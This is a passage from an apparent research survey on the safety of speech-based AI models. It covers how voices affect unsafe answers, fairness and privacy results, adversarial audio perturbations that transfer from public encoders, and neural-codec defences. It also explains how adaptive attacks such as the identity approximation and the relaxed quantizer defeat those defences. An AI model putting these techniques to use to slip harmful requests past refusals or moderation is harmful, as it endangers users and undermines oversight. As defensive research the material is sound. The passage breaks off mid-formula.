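*Safety for Whom?* found that a speaker's apparent age and sex had almost no effect on how often Qwen2.5-Omni-7B answered unsafely. The researchers synthesised about a tenth of their harmful requests to wearable assistants in five voices. Unsafe answers ranged from 68.3% to 72.1% across the voices, with no significant difference between any two. For requests that could hurt the user, both child voices got unsafe answers 80.6% of the time, no less often than adult voices. This agrees with Yang and colleagues' finding that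 an untrained Qwen2.5-Omni largely ignores age. An attacker therefore gains nothing by sounding older, but children also get no extra protection.

### Fairness and privacy

Some differences between voices should never affect an answer. *VoxSafeBench* plays the model two speakers with the same script, along with a question about which to choose, for example as the better candidate for a job. The fair response is to stay neutral. On English questions about criminality, Gemini 3 Pro stayed neutral 97.3% of the time when a written description gave the demographic difference, but 27.9% of the time when only the voices differed.

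The original question offered no neutral option, which pushed models to choose. Adding one raised the average rate of fair answers to the voice-only questions from 2.8% to 14.3%, so most answers were still unfair. The choices often followed stereotypes. For instance, Gemini 3 Flash tended to choose the female voice for jobs that mostly women hold.

Researchers also disagree about which speaker traits should affect a model's response. Yang and colleagues trained their models to respond differently to male and female voices, but only on matters of biological difference or religious or cultural norms. They acknowledge that a voice may not match a person's gender identity. Mangla left the speaker's gender out of every scenario. A developer who trains a backbone to detect age also has to decide how it should respond to the other traits it can detect.

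To protect privacy, a model sometimes has to use the voice or the background sound. In one *VoxSafeBench* task, a user asks a sensitive question while other people are audible nearby. GPT-4o Audio answered directly in 91.5% of cases, while Gemini 3 Pro took the listeners into account in 94.3%, mostly by warning the user and then answering. In another task, a model must tell a secret only to the person who shared it. Gemini 3 Pro, the most accurate model, still revealed the secret to impostors about 36% of the time.

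The same information lets a model profile its users. Gemini 3 Flash guessed a speaker's income group from the voice with 51.7% accuracy, compared with 33.3% by chance. Qwen3-Omni refused 0.26% of requests to infer such traits, while GPT-4o Audio refused 44.7%.

### Would a narrower front end help?

A front end that passes on only a transcript would prevent some of these problems. The backbone would receive the same words whether the speaker was panicked or calm, apart from recognition errors. This could cut harmful answers to panicked requests from 38 in 95 to about 4 if Qian and Li's figures are typical, but it would make almost no difference if the 2025 figures are. It would not affect attacks that work through the wording.

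A transcript would also remove many instructions hidden in the background. *VoxSafeBench* placed harmful instructions behind a harmless request. Depending on the model, between 47% and 82% of the resulting unsafe answers involved an instruction that the model handled safely when it was played alone. Whisper's transcripts left out 35 of the 36 second voices in VoxParity, so they would probably have dropped most of these instructions too. But transcription can remove warnings in the same way, since the second voices in VoxParity include a person coaching a caller and a faint mayday under a radio check.

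Unfair treatment wouldn't disappear either. Recognisers make more errors on some accents, so the backbone would receive a less accurate version of those speakers' requests. *VoxSafeBench* discarded synthetic recordings with a word error rate above 5%, which removed 9.2% of the clips in African English and 6.8% in Indian English, but at most 5.3% in any variety of Chinese.

The median system in VoxParity would lose little today by switching to a transcript, since it scores no better than the cascade. The leading systems would lose more, because they carried out the routine request on only 34% of calls that needed protection, compared with 58% for the cascade. The larger loss would be to future training. Qwen2.5-Omni could improve from 5 to 68 suitable answers only because the child's voice had reached the backbone. Coarse tokens are not a reliable compromise, because they can still carry a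 good deal of the voice.

Another option is to send the backbone a transcript with a written description of the voice and background, which a developer could design to include age but leave out accent. In VoxParity, a text-only model that received the exact transcript and a description scored 0.76 on calls with a cue, while the best audio system without help scored 0.57. However, those descriptions came from the instructions used to make the recordings, so they were always right. When an automatic transcriber added its own tags for emotion and sound events, the cascade's score on audio was only 0.06 above its score on the exact transcript. This design depends on the network that writes the description, because the backbone never receives any cue that network misses.

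If the backbone's input preserves the speaker's voice, safety training has more to teach. The backbone must learn to take extra care with a child but still refuse harmful requests from someone who sounds desperate. The training data could include both harmless questions whose answers depend on the speaker and harmful requests that get a refusal in every voice. The main experiments by Yang and colleagues and by Wang and colleagues cover only the harmless questions, so they don't show whether a model that has learned to respond to distress becomes easier to sway with a panicked voice.

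## Small perturbations that change what the encoder reports

A person and a model can both detect a panicked voice or a smoke alarm in a recording. But when a recording has been adversarially perturbed, a person still understands the original words, while the model may not. If the child's question about the tablets reaches the backbone as a question about something else, the backbone's safety training cannot act on what the child asked.

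### From one recogniser to many

Research on this problem began with speech recognisers. In *Audio Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2018) chose ten wrong sentences for each of 100 short recordings, and in every case found a perturbation that made Mozilla's version of the DeepSpeech recogniser output exactly the chosen sentence. On average, the perturbation's peak amplitude was 31 decibels below that of the speech, or about 3% of it. They also made the recogniser transcribe clips of classical music as sentences and speech as silence.

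The attackers needed to know all the recogniser's weights, and they fed it the altered audio file directly, without a loudspeaker or a microphone. For some years, perturbations computed for one recogniser hardly worked on another. *Watch What You Pretrain For* (Olivier, Abdullah and Raj, 2022) cites earlier tests in which perturbations failed to transfer even between large recognisers with identical training.

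They got very different results when they altered 85 recordings using public recognisers built on HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0, a similar self-supervised network, and then gave them to 12 other recognisers. The eight with self-supervised pretraining all had word error rates of at least 100%, and six of them reproduced the attacker's chosen sentence with 50 to 81% word accuracy. The four without such pretraining reproduced almost none of it, but their word error rates were still 63 to 91%. Evidently, alterations made using one recogniser can disrupt another's transcript more easily than they can control its wording.

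More recent attacks disturb the encoder's output instead of aiming for a particular transcript. In experiments on images, *On the Adversarial Robustness of Discrete Image Tokenizers* (2026) found that attacking only the tokenizer usually did nearly as much damage as attacking the whole classifier. Zhang and colleagues applied this approach to speech. They computed perturbations that push the outputs of several public encoders away from their normal values, then tested the altered recordings on other systems.

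### Inside a cell and across a boundary

A quantizer divides the space of encoder outputs into cells, one for each codebook entry, and assigns the same token to every vector in a cell. Suppose the encoder produces a single number for each frame and the codebook entries are 0, 1, 2 and 3. The boundaries lie halfway between the entries, at 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5. One frame of the clean recording gives 1.40, so the nearest entry is 1.

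| Encoder output | Nearest entry | Change without a quantizer | Change after the quantizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 (clean) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.45 | 1 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 1.49 | 1 | 0.09 | 0 |
| 1.51 | 2 | 0.11 | 1 |
| 1.80 | 2 | 0.40 | 1 |

With continuous features, a slightly larger perturbation makes a slightly larger change to the vector the backbone receives. The quantizer removes the change completely while the value stays below 1.5, but once the value crosses 1.5, the output changes by about nine times as much as the input. A clean value of 1.00 is in the middle of its cell, so any shift smaller than 0.5 would have left the output the same.

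If clean values are spread evenly and all of them shift by an amount s smaller than the quantizer's step size of 1, a share s of them cross a boundary and change by 1. The average change is therefore s, the same as without a quantizer. In this example, the quantizer replaces small changes in every frame with large changes in a few, and an attacker can look for a perturbation that pushes many frames over a boundary at once.

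A small perturbation is more likely to change a token when the quantizer's cells are smaller. *StableToken* measured how many tokens change under ordinary noise, averaged over six kinds. For SpeechTokenizer, 26.7% changed with only the first codebook, 45.4% with three and 62.1% with all eight. This fits the earlier point that later codebooks code finer detail. For GLM-4-Voice's tokenizer, which has a single codebook, 31.1% changed. Designers can lower these rates, as StableToken's own tokenizer did with 10.2%, and Van Niekerk and colleagues roughly halved the changes compared with their baselines.

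*Defensive Quantization* (Lin, Gan and Han, 2019) tested image classifiers whose internal numbers were rounded to a few bits, a simpler kind of quantization than a codebook of vectors. After the first layer, rounding shrank the difference between clean and attacked images if the attack was weak and enlarged it if the attack was stronger. Each layer also amplified the change, so later layers received changes too large for rounding to remove. Rounding to five bits barely affected accuracy on clean images but cut accuracy under attack from 39.3% to 30.2%. When Lin and colleagues trained the network to amplify changes less, the same rounding raised accuracy under attack from 49.1% to 51.8%. Whether quantization helps therefore depends on how much the preceding layers amplify a change.

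Speech encoders can magnify it a great deal. Zhang and colleagues followed their perturbation through S3Tokenizer, the transcription-trained tokenizer from CosyVoice, and measured the relative change at each stage:

‖z(x + δ) − z(x)‖ / ‖z(x)‖

Here x is the recording, δ the perturbation and z the output of the stage. The change was 0.154 in the waveform, 0.771 in the mel spectrogram and 1.520 in the encoder's output, nearly ten times the change in the waveform. On this scale, two vectors of equal length at right angles differ by 1.41, so little of the original output was left for the quantizer to preserve, and it gave a different token in 99.7% of positions. Computing the spectrogram made the change five times larger before any neural network had run, and the encoder then roughly doubled it.

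### Direction matters more than loudness

To check whether added noise alone caused the damage, Zhang and colleagues compared the perturbation with random noise of the same energy. They also shifted the perturbation in time so that it no longer lined up with the speech.

| Added sound | HuBERT, word error rate | S3Tokenizer, tokens changed |
|---|---|---|
| Optimised perturbation | 192.84% | 99.88% |
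| Random noise, same energy | 9.83% | 56.12% |
| Optimised perturbation, moved in time | 13.92% | not reported |

The perturbation still caused a word error rate of 59.05% when its amplitude was halved, which cut its energy to a quarter. A recogniser that copes well with noise can therefore be very vulnerable to deliberate perturbations.

Geometry explains much of the gap. A recording with n samples is a point in a space of n dimensions, and for a small perturbation the encoder's output is roughly

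f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + Jδ

where the matrix J describes how strongly the output responds to a change in each sample. Some directions in this space move the output far more than others. Random noise spreads over all n directions, so only about 1/√n of its size typically lies along any particular one. For ten seconds of speech at 16,000 samples per second, that is 1/400. An optimised perturbation can concentrate on the directions that do the most damage. The real advantage is smaller than 400, because there are many damaging directions and the approximation is crude for changes of this size. J also depends on x, which explains why the perturbation lost most of its effect once it no longer matched the speech.

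Noise changed more than half of S3Tokenizer's tokens, yet noise at a similar level hardly affects most recognisers. Zhang and colleagues point out that a changed token does not always mean a lost word, since the new token may stand for nearly the same sound. The share of changed tokens is therefore a poor measure of how much a backbone will misunderstand.

The perturbations in these experiments were also louder than "small" suggests. Their amplitude was about 15% of the speech's, and Zhang and colleagues compare them to the background noise of a café or street. Twenty listeners rated the sound quality 3.01 out of 5 but the match with the original words 4.32, so people could still follow the speech.

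### Results on recognisers and audio language models

The next table gives word error rates on 200 English recordings from many speakers. Zhang and colleagues computed the perturbation using the encoders of the first two recognisers and did not use the internals of the other seven. Of those seven, four are open models and the last three are closed commercial services.

| Recogniser | Clean | Random noise | Optimised perturbation |
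|---|---|---|---|
| HuBERT | 6.3% | 10.7% | 189.3% |
| Whisper | 0.9% | 1.3% | 125.9% |
| VibeVoice-ASR | 1.4% | 3.9% | 103.9% |
| FireRedASR | 5.9% | 11.0% | 65.4% |
| Fun-ASR | 1.0% | 2.1% | 63.8% |
| Qwen3-ASR | 1.0% | 1.7% | 37.4% |
| iFlytek | 1.9% | 3.5% | 71.7% |
| GPT-4o mini Transcribe | 1.9% | 9.8% | 49.5% |
| Doubao | 3.0% | 2.7% | 29.9% |

The paper's average of 81.9% includes HuBERT and Whisper. The other seven recognisers average 60.2%, compared with 2.3% on clean speech and 4.9% with noise. Results in Chinese varied more, from 6.3% for Doubao to 144.6% for VibeVoice-ASR.

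Error rates above 100% usually mean the recogniser added words that weren't spoken. One recording contained the ten words "roaming endlessly around the park she wants to go home". Whisper's transcript mentioned the Olympics and ended by repeating "have fun watching people" three times.

Audio language models did no better at transcription. Their word error rate averaged 58.3% across 11 combinations of model and dataset. Qwen2-Audio's rate rose from 3.0% to 97.3% on one English dataset, and Gemini 3 Flash's reached 81.3% in Chinese. A powerful backbone evidently doesn't recover the original words from context.

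The models also answered 100 questions about audio clips, with another language model scoring the answers.

| Model | Clean | Perturbed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 6.63 | 4.58 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 7.73 | 5.23 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 8.14 | 6.20 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 7.81 | 5.89 |

Average quality fell by 28%. This effect was milder than the one on transcription, perhaps because many questions don't depend on every word. The three open models use continuous features, and Google hasn't disclosed Gemini's design. Zhang and colleagues call any such front end a "speech tokenizer", with or without a quantizer, so their evidence that the tokenizer is a bottleneck is evidence about encoders.

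### Why one model's failure becomes another's

If a developer builds a speech model on a frozen public encoder, an attacker can download the same encoder and use it to find perturbations that change its output. These perturbations change the output of the product's encoder by exactly the same amount, whatever the projector and backbone do next, so the attacker can disturb the input to those components without access to them.

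Perturbations computed on a public encoder can still work after the encoder is fine-tuned. Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues (2026), in *TransferBreaker*, fine-tuned four public recognisers, two of them versions of Whisper, on Polish, Portuguese and Arabic. They then computed perturbations using only the original public models. Each perturbation had at most about 1/500 of the energy of the speech, so it was much quieter than those in the experiments above. On average over the 12 combinations of recogniser and language, the perturbations raised the fine-tuned recognisers' word error rate from 16.4% to 92.6%. The public models averaged 136%, so fine-tuning removed only part of the weakness. Fine-tuning on up to 1,000 hours of data did not eliminate it. A special training method cut the 92.6% to 27.8%, but error rates were between 37% and 49% in tests on Polish and Portuguese where the attackers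 trained their own copy with the same method.

Transfer between encoders with separate origins is harder to explain. Olivier and colleagues attribute it to self-supervised training, which they say leads different networks to rely on similar patterns in speech. Zhang and colleagues tested a similar idea by looking for a direction of change that all their chosen encoders respond to. On 30 recordings, a perturbation along this direction alone gave HuBERT a word error rate of 155%. The full perturbation gave 192%, and what remained after removing the shared direction gave 26%. But HuBERT was one of the encoders used to find the direction, so the test doesn't show that encoders outside that group respond to it.

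They also suggest that encoders fail together because they all start from a mel spectrogram. That can't be the whole explanation, since HuBERT reads the waveform directly. Shared weights don't fully explain it either. Qwen3-Omni lost more points on the audio questions than Qwen2-Audio did, although Alibaba trained Qwen3-Omni's encoder from scratch and Qwen2-Audio's comes from Whisper. In *Hearing the Unspoken*, Xie, Cullen and colleagues (2026) caution that a weakness in one generation of recognisers does not necessarily transfer to the next.

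A similar encoder output does not guarantee a similar transcript. Under attack, HuBERT's last-layer outputs had an average cosine similarity of only 0.079 with the clean ones, while Whisper's stayed at 0.854. Whisper's transcripts still had more word errors than the recordings had words. The part of Whisper's output that changed must have affected the words far more than the similarity score suggests, so developers can't certify an encoder as robust by that score alone.

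### The same encoder before and after quantization

Zhang and colleagues also ran a comparison that bears on whether discrete tokens protect a model. They connected a small language model, SmolLM2-135M, to StableToken, using either the vectors just before the quantizer or the quantizer's output. They trained the language model to identify the intent of spoken commands, using only clean recordings. The table gives its scores.

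| Input to the language model | Clean | Random noise | Optimised perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before quantization | 96.7 | 95.4 | 35.0 |
| After quantization | 91.0 | 89.5 | 27.9 |

Quantization gave no protection here. The perturbation caused a loss of 61.7 points before the quantizer and 63.1 after it, a difference too small to show that quantization made the damage worse. This was a favourable case for discrete tokens, because StableToken was designed to keep its tokens stable under noise and lost only about one point to random noise in either version.

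The comparison is more informative than one between finished models because both rows use the same encoder, but it still isn't a fair test of quantization. StableToken's encoder started from Whisper large-v3, and the perturbation was computed partly against Whisper's encoder, so the disturbance reaching the quantizer was probably large. Quantization protects least against large disturbances. A weaker one might have stayed within the quantizer's cells and left the tokens unchanged. The attack also wasn't adapted to either version, and one aimed at the token boundaries might do more damage to the quantized version. Finally, the result comes from one tokenizer, one small backbone and one simple task.

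The encoder may have destroyed the information about the command or only moved it into an unfamiliar form. The language model had never trained on perturbed recordings, so it could have failed in either case. Training the language model on perturbed recordings while keeping the encoder frozen would help show which happened. Zhang and colleagues changed the encoder instead. Their noise-trained tokenizer, ROSETok, scored 62.4 under the same attack before quantization. This change affected the score much more than adding or removing StableToken's quantizer did.

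### Mishearing and harmful compliance

These experiments count wrong words, wrong commands and poor answers, but they don't measure whether a model complies with a harmful request. Feng and colleagues review other studies in which altered audio made both discrete-input and continuous-input models comply with requests they should refuse.

Mishearing can be dangerous even when refusal works correctly. If the child's question reaches a well-trained backbone as a question about vitamins for an adult, the backbone may give a sensible answer to the wrong question, and the child may act on it. Zhang and colleagues also warn that people could use such perturbations to hide speech from automatic moderation. More refusal training would not help in either case, because the request that reaches the backbone looks harmless. The remedy has to get the correct words to the backbone or make the model check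 the words it received before it answers.

When a model complies with a harmful request, by contrast, its backbone has received enough of the request to answer it harmfully. The perturbation may have entered through a fragile encoder, but the backbone still produced the answer, so training either the encoder or the backbone could in principle prevent it. Developers cannot use word error rate to check whether such training has worked, because a model can still comply when the perturbation leaves every word intact.

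## Passing audio through a neural codec as a defence

An adversarial perturbation is often too quiet for listeners to notice, and codecs are designed to discard such detail. A developer can therefore encode and decode each recording with a codec, then give the model the decoded audio instead of the original. If the codec removes the perturbation and keeps the words, the model receives what the speaker said without the attack. This defence can be added to any existing recogniser or speech model without retraining.

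This defence relies on the codec dropping the perturbation, but an attacker who knows about the codec can search for one that it keeps.

### From MP3 to WaveGuard

Researchers first tried ordinary compression as a defence. In *ADAGIO*, Das, Shanbhogue and colleagues (2018) altered 500 recordings so that the DeepSpeech recogniser would write a phrase chosen by the attacker. The attack worked on 92.45% of them without a defence, and on none after compression with MP3 or the speech codec AMR. But compression only partly restored the original words. The word error rate under attack fell from 128.7% to 78.0% with MP3 and 66.6% with AMR. On unaltered recordings, it rose from 36.9% to 40.0% with MP3 and 48.8% with AMR.

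These attacks did not account for the compression. Das and colleagues didn't test any that did, because they found them too slow and often unable to converge. But Carlini and Wagner had already made perturbations that survived MP3 compression, although these were about 15 decibels louder, or five to six times the amplitude.

Later results for MP3 were weaker. *MP3 Compression To Diminish Adversarial Noise in End-to-End Speech Recognition* (Andronic, Kürzinger and colleagues, 2020) reports that an attack raised the character error rate from 17.8% to 70.5%, and that the full defence lowered it to 57.4%. MP3 accounts for only 4.8 points of that drop. The rest came from an earlier step that converted the altered features back into sound. Compression also made ordinary noise more harmful, raising the character error rate under moderate white noise from 32.7% to 51.2%.

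Rajaratnam, Shah and Kalita (2018), in *Isolated and Ensemble Audio Preprocessing Methods for Detecting Adversarial Examples*, used compression to detect attacks instead of removing them. They treated a recording as an attack if a keyword recogniser gave a different answer after compression. This method detected 70.7% of altered recordings with MP3 and 88.5% with Speex, a codec designed for speech. They warned that attackers who knew about the compression could adapt to it.

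Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues (2021), in *WaveGuard*, extended this approach to full transcripts and tested that warning. Their system transcribes both the recording x and a transformed version g(x), and raises an alarm if

d(f(x), f(g(x))) > t

where f is the recogniser, d the character error rate between the two transcripts and t a threshold. Ordinary speech gives nearly the same transcript both times, while a perturbation often stops working after a slight change. A voice assistant that detected a problem could ask the child to repeat the question.

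The study tested five transformations, none of them a neural codec. Detection accuracy was between 83% and 100% against attacks designed without regard to the defence. Against attacks designed for each transformation, accuracy fell to 50%, no better than guessing, for lowering the sampling rate, rounding the samples and filtering. The other two transformations rebuild the sound from a compact description, either a mel spectrogram or linear predictive coding, which models the vocal tract. Their detection accuracy was still 95.5% and 86.0%, respectively, when the perturbations were about 29 decibels below the speech. These two defences failed completely only when the perturbations were 15 to 17 decibels below the speech, which is easy to hear.

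Neural codecs also rebuild sound from a compact description. Chen, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Codec-based Adversarial Sample Detection for Speaker Verification*, tested 15 of them as a way to detect recordings altered to fool systems that decide whether two recordings come from the same person. They compared the system's similarity score before and after the codec, and set the alarm threshold so that one genuine recording in 1,000 would trigger it. DAC with 12 codebooks detected 95.7% of altered recordings, while EnCodec with two detected 14.9%. With two codebooks, EnCodec changes genuine voices so much that their scores overlap with those of altered recordings. None of the attacks in the study were designed to account for the codec.

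### Three codecs in front of two recognisers

Prescott, Lertpetchpun and Narayanan (2026), in *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR*, studied how the number of codebooks affects this defence. They placed EnCodec, DAC and Mimi, each with between 2 and 32 codebooks, in front of the small "base" versions of Whisper and wav2vec 2.0, without retraining the codecs or recognisers. They tested on recordings from the clean part of LibriSpeech, using attacks designed to cause wrong words rather than a particular sentence.

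The first attack used the recogniser's internals but did not account for the codec. In the results below, it could change each sample by at most 0.1% of the recording's peak amplitude. Random noise within the same limit gave Whisper a word error rate of 5.21%, compared with 5.25% for clean speech, so the errors the attack caused came from the perturbation's design and not its loudness.

| Processing before recognition | Bitrate | Whisper, word error rate | wav2vec 2.0, word error rate |
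|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 38.46% | 10.06% |
| MP3 | 8 kbps | 19.59% | 17.51% |
| Opus | 4.5 kbps | 19.22% | 16.66% |
| EnCodec, 6 codebooks | 4.5 kbps | 10.53% | 5.67% |
| DAC, 6 codebooks | 4.5 kbps | 11.07% | 6.28% |
| Mimi, 32 codebooks | 4.4 kbps | 8.94% | 5.17% |

Mimi removed most of the errors that the attack had added. MP3 and Opus, a codec for internet calls, halved Whisper's error rate but made wav2vec 2.0's higher than it was with no defence. Opus and the neural codecs ran at nearly the same bitrate, so the amount of compression can't explain the difference. The neural codecs preserved speech much better at that rate, scoring 0.92 to 0.96 on an automatic measure of intelligibility where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.73 for Opus.

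The results for wav2vec 2.0 are less informative. Even with no codec and 20 times the budget, the attack raised its word error rate only to 34%, while Whisper's reached 96%. Olivier and colleagues had raised similar recognisers' error rates above 100%, so the attack used here may have been weak against wav2vec 2.0.

### Why middle depths looked best

When Prescott and colleagues varied the number of codebooks, the word error rate under this attack was often high with very few codebooks, lowest with an intermediate number, and higher again with many.

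Using few codebooks damages the speech itself. *Codec-SUPERB* (Wu, Chung and colleagues, 2024) measured this by passing unaltered speech through EnCodec and running a large version of Whisper on the output.

| EnCodec codebooks | Bitrate | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| No codec | – | 2.96% |
| 2 | 1.5 kbps | 9.21% |
| 4 | 3 kbps | 4.34% |
| 8 | 6 kbps | 3.49% |
| 16 | 12 kbps | 3.22% |
| 32 | 24 kbps | 3.17% |

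Most of the improvement comes by the eighth codebook. Later codebooks add finer detail, which can include the perturbation. In the earlier example of residual quantization, the encoder's output was (2.7, 1.2). Suppose a perturbation moves it to (2.7, 0.9). With one codebook, the decoder receives (3, 1) in both cases, so the perturbation disappears, but the clean vector is off by 0.36. With two codebooks, the clean vector is off by only 0.07, but the decoder now receives (2.75, 1.25) for the clean vector and (2.75, 0.75) for the altered one, so quantization has enlarged the perturbation from 0.3 to 0.5.

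The best number of codebooks for one codec doesn't carry over to another. Each EnCodec or DAC codebook carries 750 bits per second and each Mimi codebook 137.5, so six EnCodec or DAC codebooks carry about as much as 32 Mimi codebooks. Mimi's 8.94% comes from its maximum of 32 codebooks, while the EnCodec and DAC figures come from near the low end of their range. Gichamba and Busogi found that speech rebuilt from eight Mimi codebooks had a word error rate of 5.52%, close to the 5.01% for DAC with 32 codebooks and more than 20 times the bitrate.

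### How a quantizer can mislead a test

A developer who relies on these results would choose a neural codec with an intermediate number of codebooks. But an attacker may know about the codec, so a fair test needs an adaptive attack designed to get past it, which quantization makes difficult to build.

Strong attacks usually follow a gradient, which measures how the recogniser's error would change if each sample of the waveform moved slightly. Software computes the gradient by working backwards from the error and multiplying together the slopes of every step in the system. A quantizer's output stays the same until its input crosses a boundary, so its slope is zero almost everywhere, which makes the whole product zero. The attack then has no direction to follow, even if a small change to the waveform would fool the recogniser.

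In the earlier example with codebook entries 0, 1, 2 and 3, the slope is zero at 1.40, even though raising the value to 1.51 changes the token.

If an attack fails for this reason, the test shows only that the attack could not search for an input that works. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) found that such failures were often mistaken for robustness. The paper examined nine defences for image classifiers from a single machine learning conference, all presented as robust to attackers with full knowledge of the system. Seven relied on blocked or misleading gradients, and better attacks defeated six of these completely and one partly.

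They also listed signs of a blocked gradient:

- An attacker who knows less about the system does better than one who knows more.
- A much larger perturbation budget barely increases the damage.
- Random guessing finds harmful perturbations that the gradient search missed.
- Even an unlimited perturbation fails to defeat the defence every time.

### Ignoring the quantizer

Athalye and colleagues proposed an approximation for defences like these. The attacker runs the real defence to see how the model responds to a recording, but computes the gradient as if the defence had returned its input unchanged, which makes the approximated slope 1 instead of zero. Individual steps may be wrong, but many steps together can still lead to a harmful perturbation. This identity approximation relies on the defence's output being close to its input, as when MP3 compresses a recording only lightly.

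Prescott and colleagues used this approximation on 500 of the recordings, averaging over slightly noisy copies to smooth out the jumps between tokens. The table gives Whisper's word error rate for three budgets, each expressed as a share of the peak amplitude. The bitrates and numbers of codebooks are the same as before.

| Defence | 0.5% | 1% | 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| MP3 | 59.2% | 104.7% | 107.5% |
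| Opus | 21.9% | 32.6% | 55.1% |
| EnCodec | 7.1% | 11.2% | 24.7% |
| DAC | 7.0% | 8.7% | 16.1% |
| Mimi | 7.0% | 10.8% | 23.2% |

These figures probably overstate how well neural codecs work as a defence, because they include one of the warning signs. The attack that accounted for the codec produced word error rates of about 7% with a budget of 0.5%, while the attack that ignored the codec produced 9 to 11% with a budget of 0.1%. Knowing about the codec should never make an attacker weaker, so the search was probably failing.

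The researchers also measured how much each attack changed the quantity it was meant to increase. With the identity approximation, that quantity changed only modestly, even at larger budgets. Hussain and colleagues had found a similar problem in WaveGuard, where the approximation failed for the mel spectrogram and linear predictive coding. Like a neural codec, both methods can rebuild speech that sounds right without matching the original waveform sample by sample.

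### Softening the quantizer

Prescott and colleagues then used a gradient that takes the codebook into account. Instead of picking only the nearest entry, this relaxed quantizer mixes all the entries, giving more weight to those nearby. For the residual r_m at stage m, entry k has the weight

w_{m,k} = exp(−‖r_m − c_{m,k}‖² / τ) / Σ_j exp(−‖r_m − c_{m,j}‖² / τ)

and the stage produces the weighted average Σ_k w_{m,k} c_{m,k}. The temperature τ controls how sharp the choice is. As τ approaches zero, nearly all the weight goes to the nearest entry, and the result approaches normal quantization. The next table applies both versions to the one-number example.

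| Encoder output | Normal quantizer | Relaxed, τ = 1 | Relaxed, τ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 1 | 1.40 | 1.12 |
| 1.45 | 1 | 1.45 | 1.27 |
| 1.51 | 2 | 1.51 | 1.55 |

Between 1.40 and 1.45, the normal quantizer's output doesn't change. The relaxed quantizer's output rises, which the search can use to find the direction of a boundary. At τ = 1, the output is almost the same as the input, so in this example the relaxed quantizer behaves like the identity approximation. At τ = 0.1, the output reflects where the entries and boundaries are. Prescott and colleagues lowered τ gradually during the search. They used the relaxed quantizer only to find the perturbations, then tested them on the original codec with its normal quantizer.

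This attack made much more progress and generally caused the most word errors of the three. Word errors rose substantially at shallow and middle depths, which removed most of the advantage of middle depths. With more codebooks, the word error rate now often fell or stayed level instead of rising, though not for DAC with Whisper.

This is probably because the attacker now searches only for perturbations that survive the codec. Strong compression, which uses few codebooks, then gives less protection but still damages the speech. The best setting in the first test, six EnCodec codebooks, therefore depended on the attacker not knowing about the codec, and a developer who chose it because of that test would have tuned the defence to the weakest attacker.

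Prescott and colleagues used the same schedule for τ with every codec and depth in the relaxed attack, and tuning the schedule to each could do more damage. The results still leave some use for codecs against attackers who don't know which defence is in place, such as someone who computes a perturbation on a public encoder and tries it on many products.

Research on images suggests that some of the protection may also be real. In *Keep It Real*, Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested learned image compressors that let gradients through, using attacks tailored to each one. At a middle attack budget, an image classifier was right 21.2% of the time behind a compressor set to produce realistic detail, 8.6% behind the same compressor set for less realism, and 0.2% behind JPEG. They suggest that invented but plausible detail, such as the texture of leaves, covers up the perturbation. At twice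 the budget, however, accuracy was below 8% with every compressor. Neural audio codecs are also trained to sound realistic, but Prescott and colleagues did not vary the degree of realism.

### From word errors to refusals

Prescott and colleagues tested two small speech recognisers on audiobook recordings and counted any wrong word as a success for the attacker. They did not test attacks meant to produce a particular sentence, and recognisers can't refuse requests. The results therefore don't show whether a codec would reduce harmful answers from a speech model. Roh, Monteuuis and colleagues (2026) later found in *Codec-Robust Attacks on Audio LLMs* that attacks on audio language models can survive codec compression.

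A codec could help with refusals only when a perturbation makes the backbone comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. If the codec removes the perturbation, the refusal should return. The defence does nothing against a harmful request spoken in a clear voice, because a good codec preserves the words.

The codec can also remove cues that a model needs to answer safely. Wu and colleagues tested how well other networks could recognise features of audio after it passed through EnCodec with eight codebooks, slightly more than Prescott and colleagues used in their main comparison. Accuracy at identifying emotion fell from 69.8% to 66.2%. A score for recognising everyday sounds fell much further, from 45.7 to 32.4, so a smoke alarm behind the child's voice might be harder to detect. The sound score was higher with DAC at 24 kbps, at 41.4, but a codec that preserves more of the background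 may also preserve more of the perturbation.

### A codec inside the model

Moshi already passes all its input through a codec, Mimi. But Mimi is part of the model, so the defence results for a codec placed in front of a recogniser don't carry over to Moshi.

The large improvement with Mimi in the first test depended on the attacker computing the perturbation for Whisper alone, without accounting for the codec. Anyone who computes a perturbation using Moshi has to include Mimi, because Moshi can't process sound without it, so the attacks that accounted for the codec are the closer comparison. A perturbation computed on some other encoder might still lose its effect in Mimi, but this would be a failure to transfer between encoders.

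A changed token can also have different effects in the two arrangements. When the codec is a separate defence, its decoder turns the tokens back into sound, which the recogniser processes like any other recording. A wrong token may then only slightly change a vowel. In a speech model, the backbone receives the tokens directly, and how much a wrong one matters depends on the backbone's training.

That training doesn't automatically make the model robust. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, backbones trained on discrete tokens still performed worse under everyday noise than those trained on continuous features.

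Andronic and colleagues tested a simpler case by training recognisers on MP3 audio. An attack raised the character error rate of a recogniser trained and tested on heavily compressed speech from 20.2% to 69.0%, nearly the 70.5% that the recogniser trained on uncompressed speech reached under attack. They added the perturbation after compression, so MP3 could not remove it. The result shows only that training on compressed speech doesn't protect a recogniser.

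Aloufi and colleagues point out that the choice between tokens and continuous features also changes which attacks are possible, because an attacker may be able to alter the tokens directly instead of the waveform. Placing a codec in front of the model doesn't make this attack possible, because the model still receives a waveform.

A separate codec is also easier to replace. A developer can change the number of codebooks or switch from EnCodec to DAC without retraining the speech model, and could choose a different setting at random for each recording. Random choices offer limited protection, though, since Athalye and colleagues defeated randomised image defences by averaging over the possibilities. If Mimi proved too fragile, Moshi's developers would have to retrain the codec, and probably also the backbone trained on its tokens.

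## Defences in the encoder compared with defences in the language model

Developers can place a codec in front of a model, which leaves the model unchanged. They can also retrain the encoder so that small changes in the sound affect its output less, or keep the encoder and change how the backbone responds. Researchers usually judge encoder defences by counting wrong words and backbone defences by counting harmful answers, so few published scores can be used to compare the two directly.

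### Voting on each bit

The tokenizer in *StableToken* is built from Whisper in much the same way as GLM-4-Voice's, but its quantizer has five parallel branches. All five read the same encoder vector h, and each has its own weights:

p_i = W_i h + b_i

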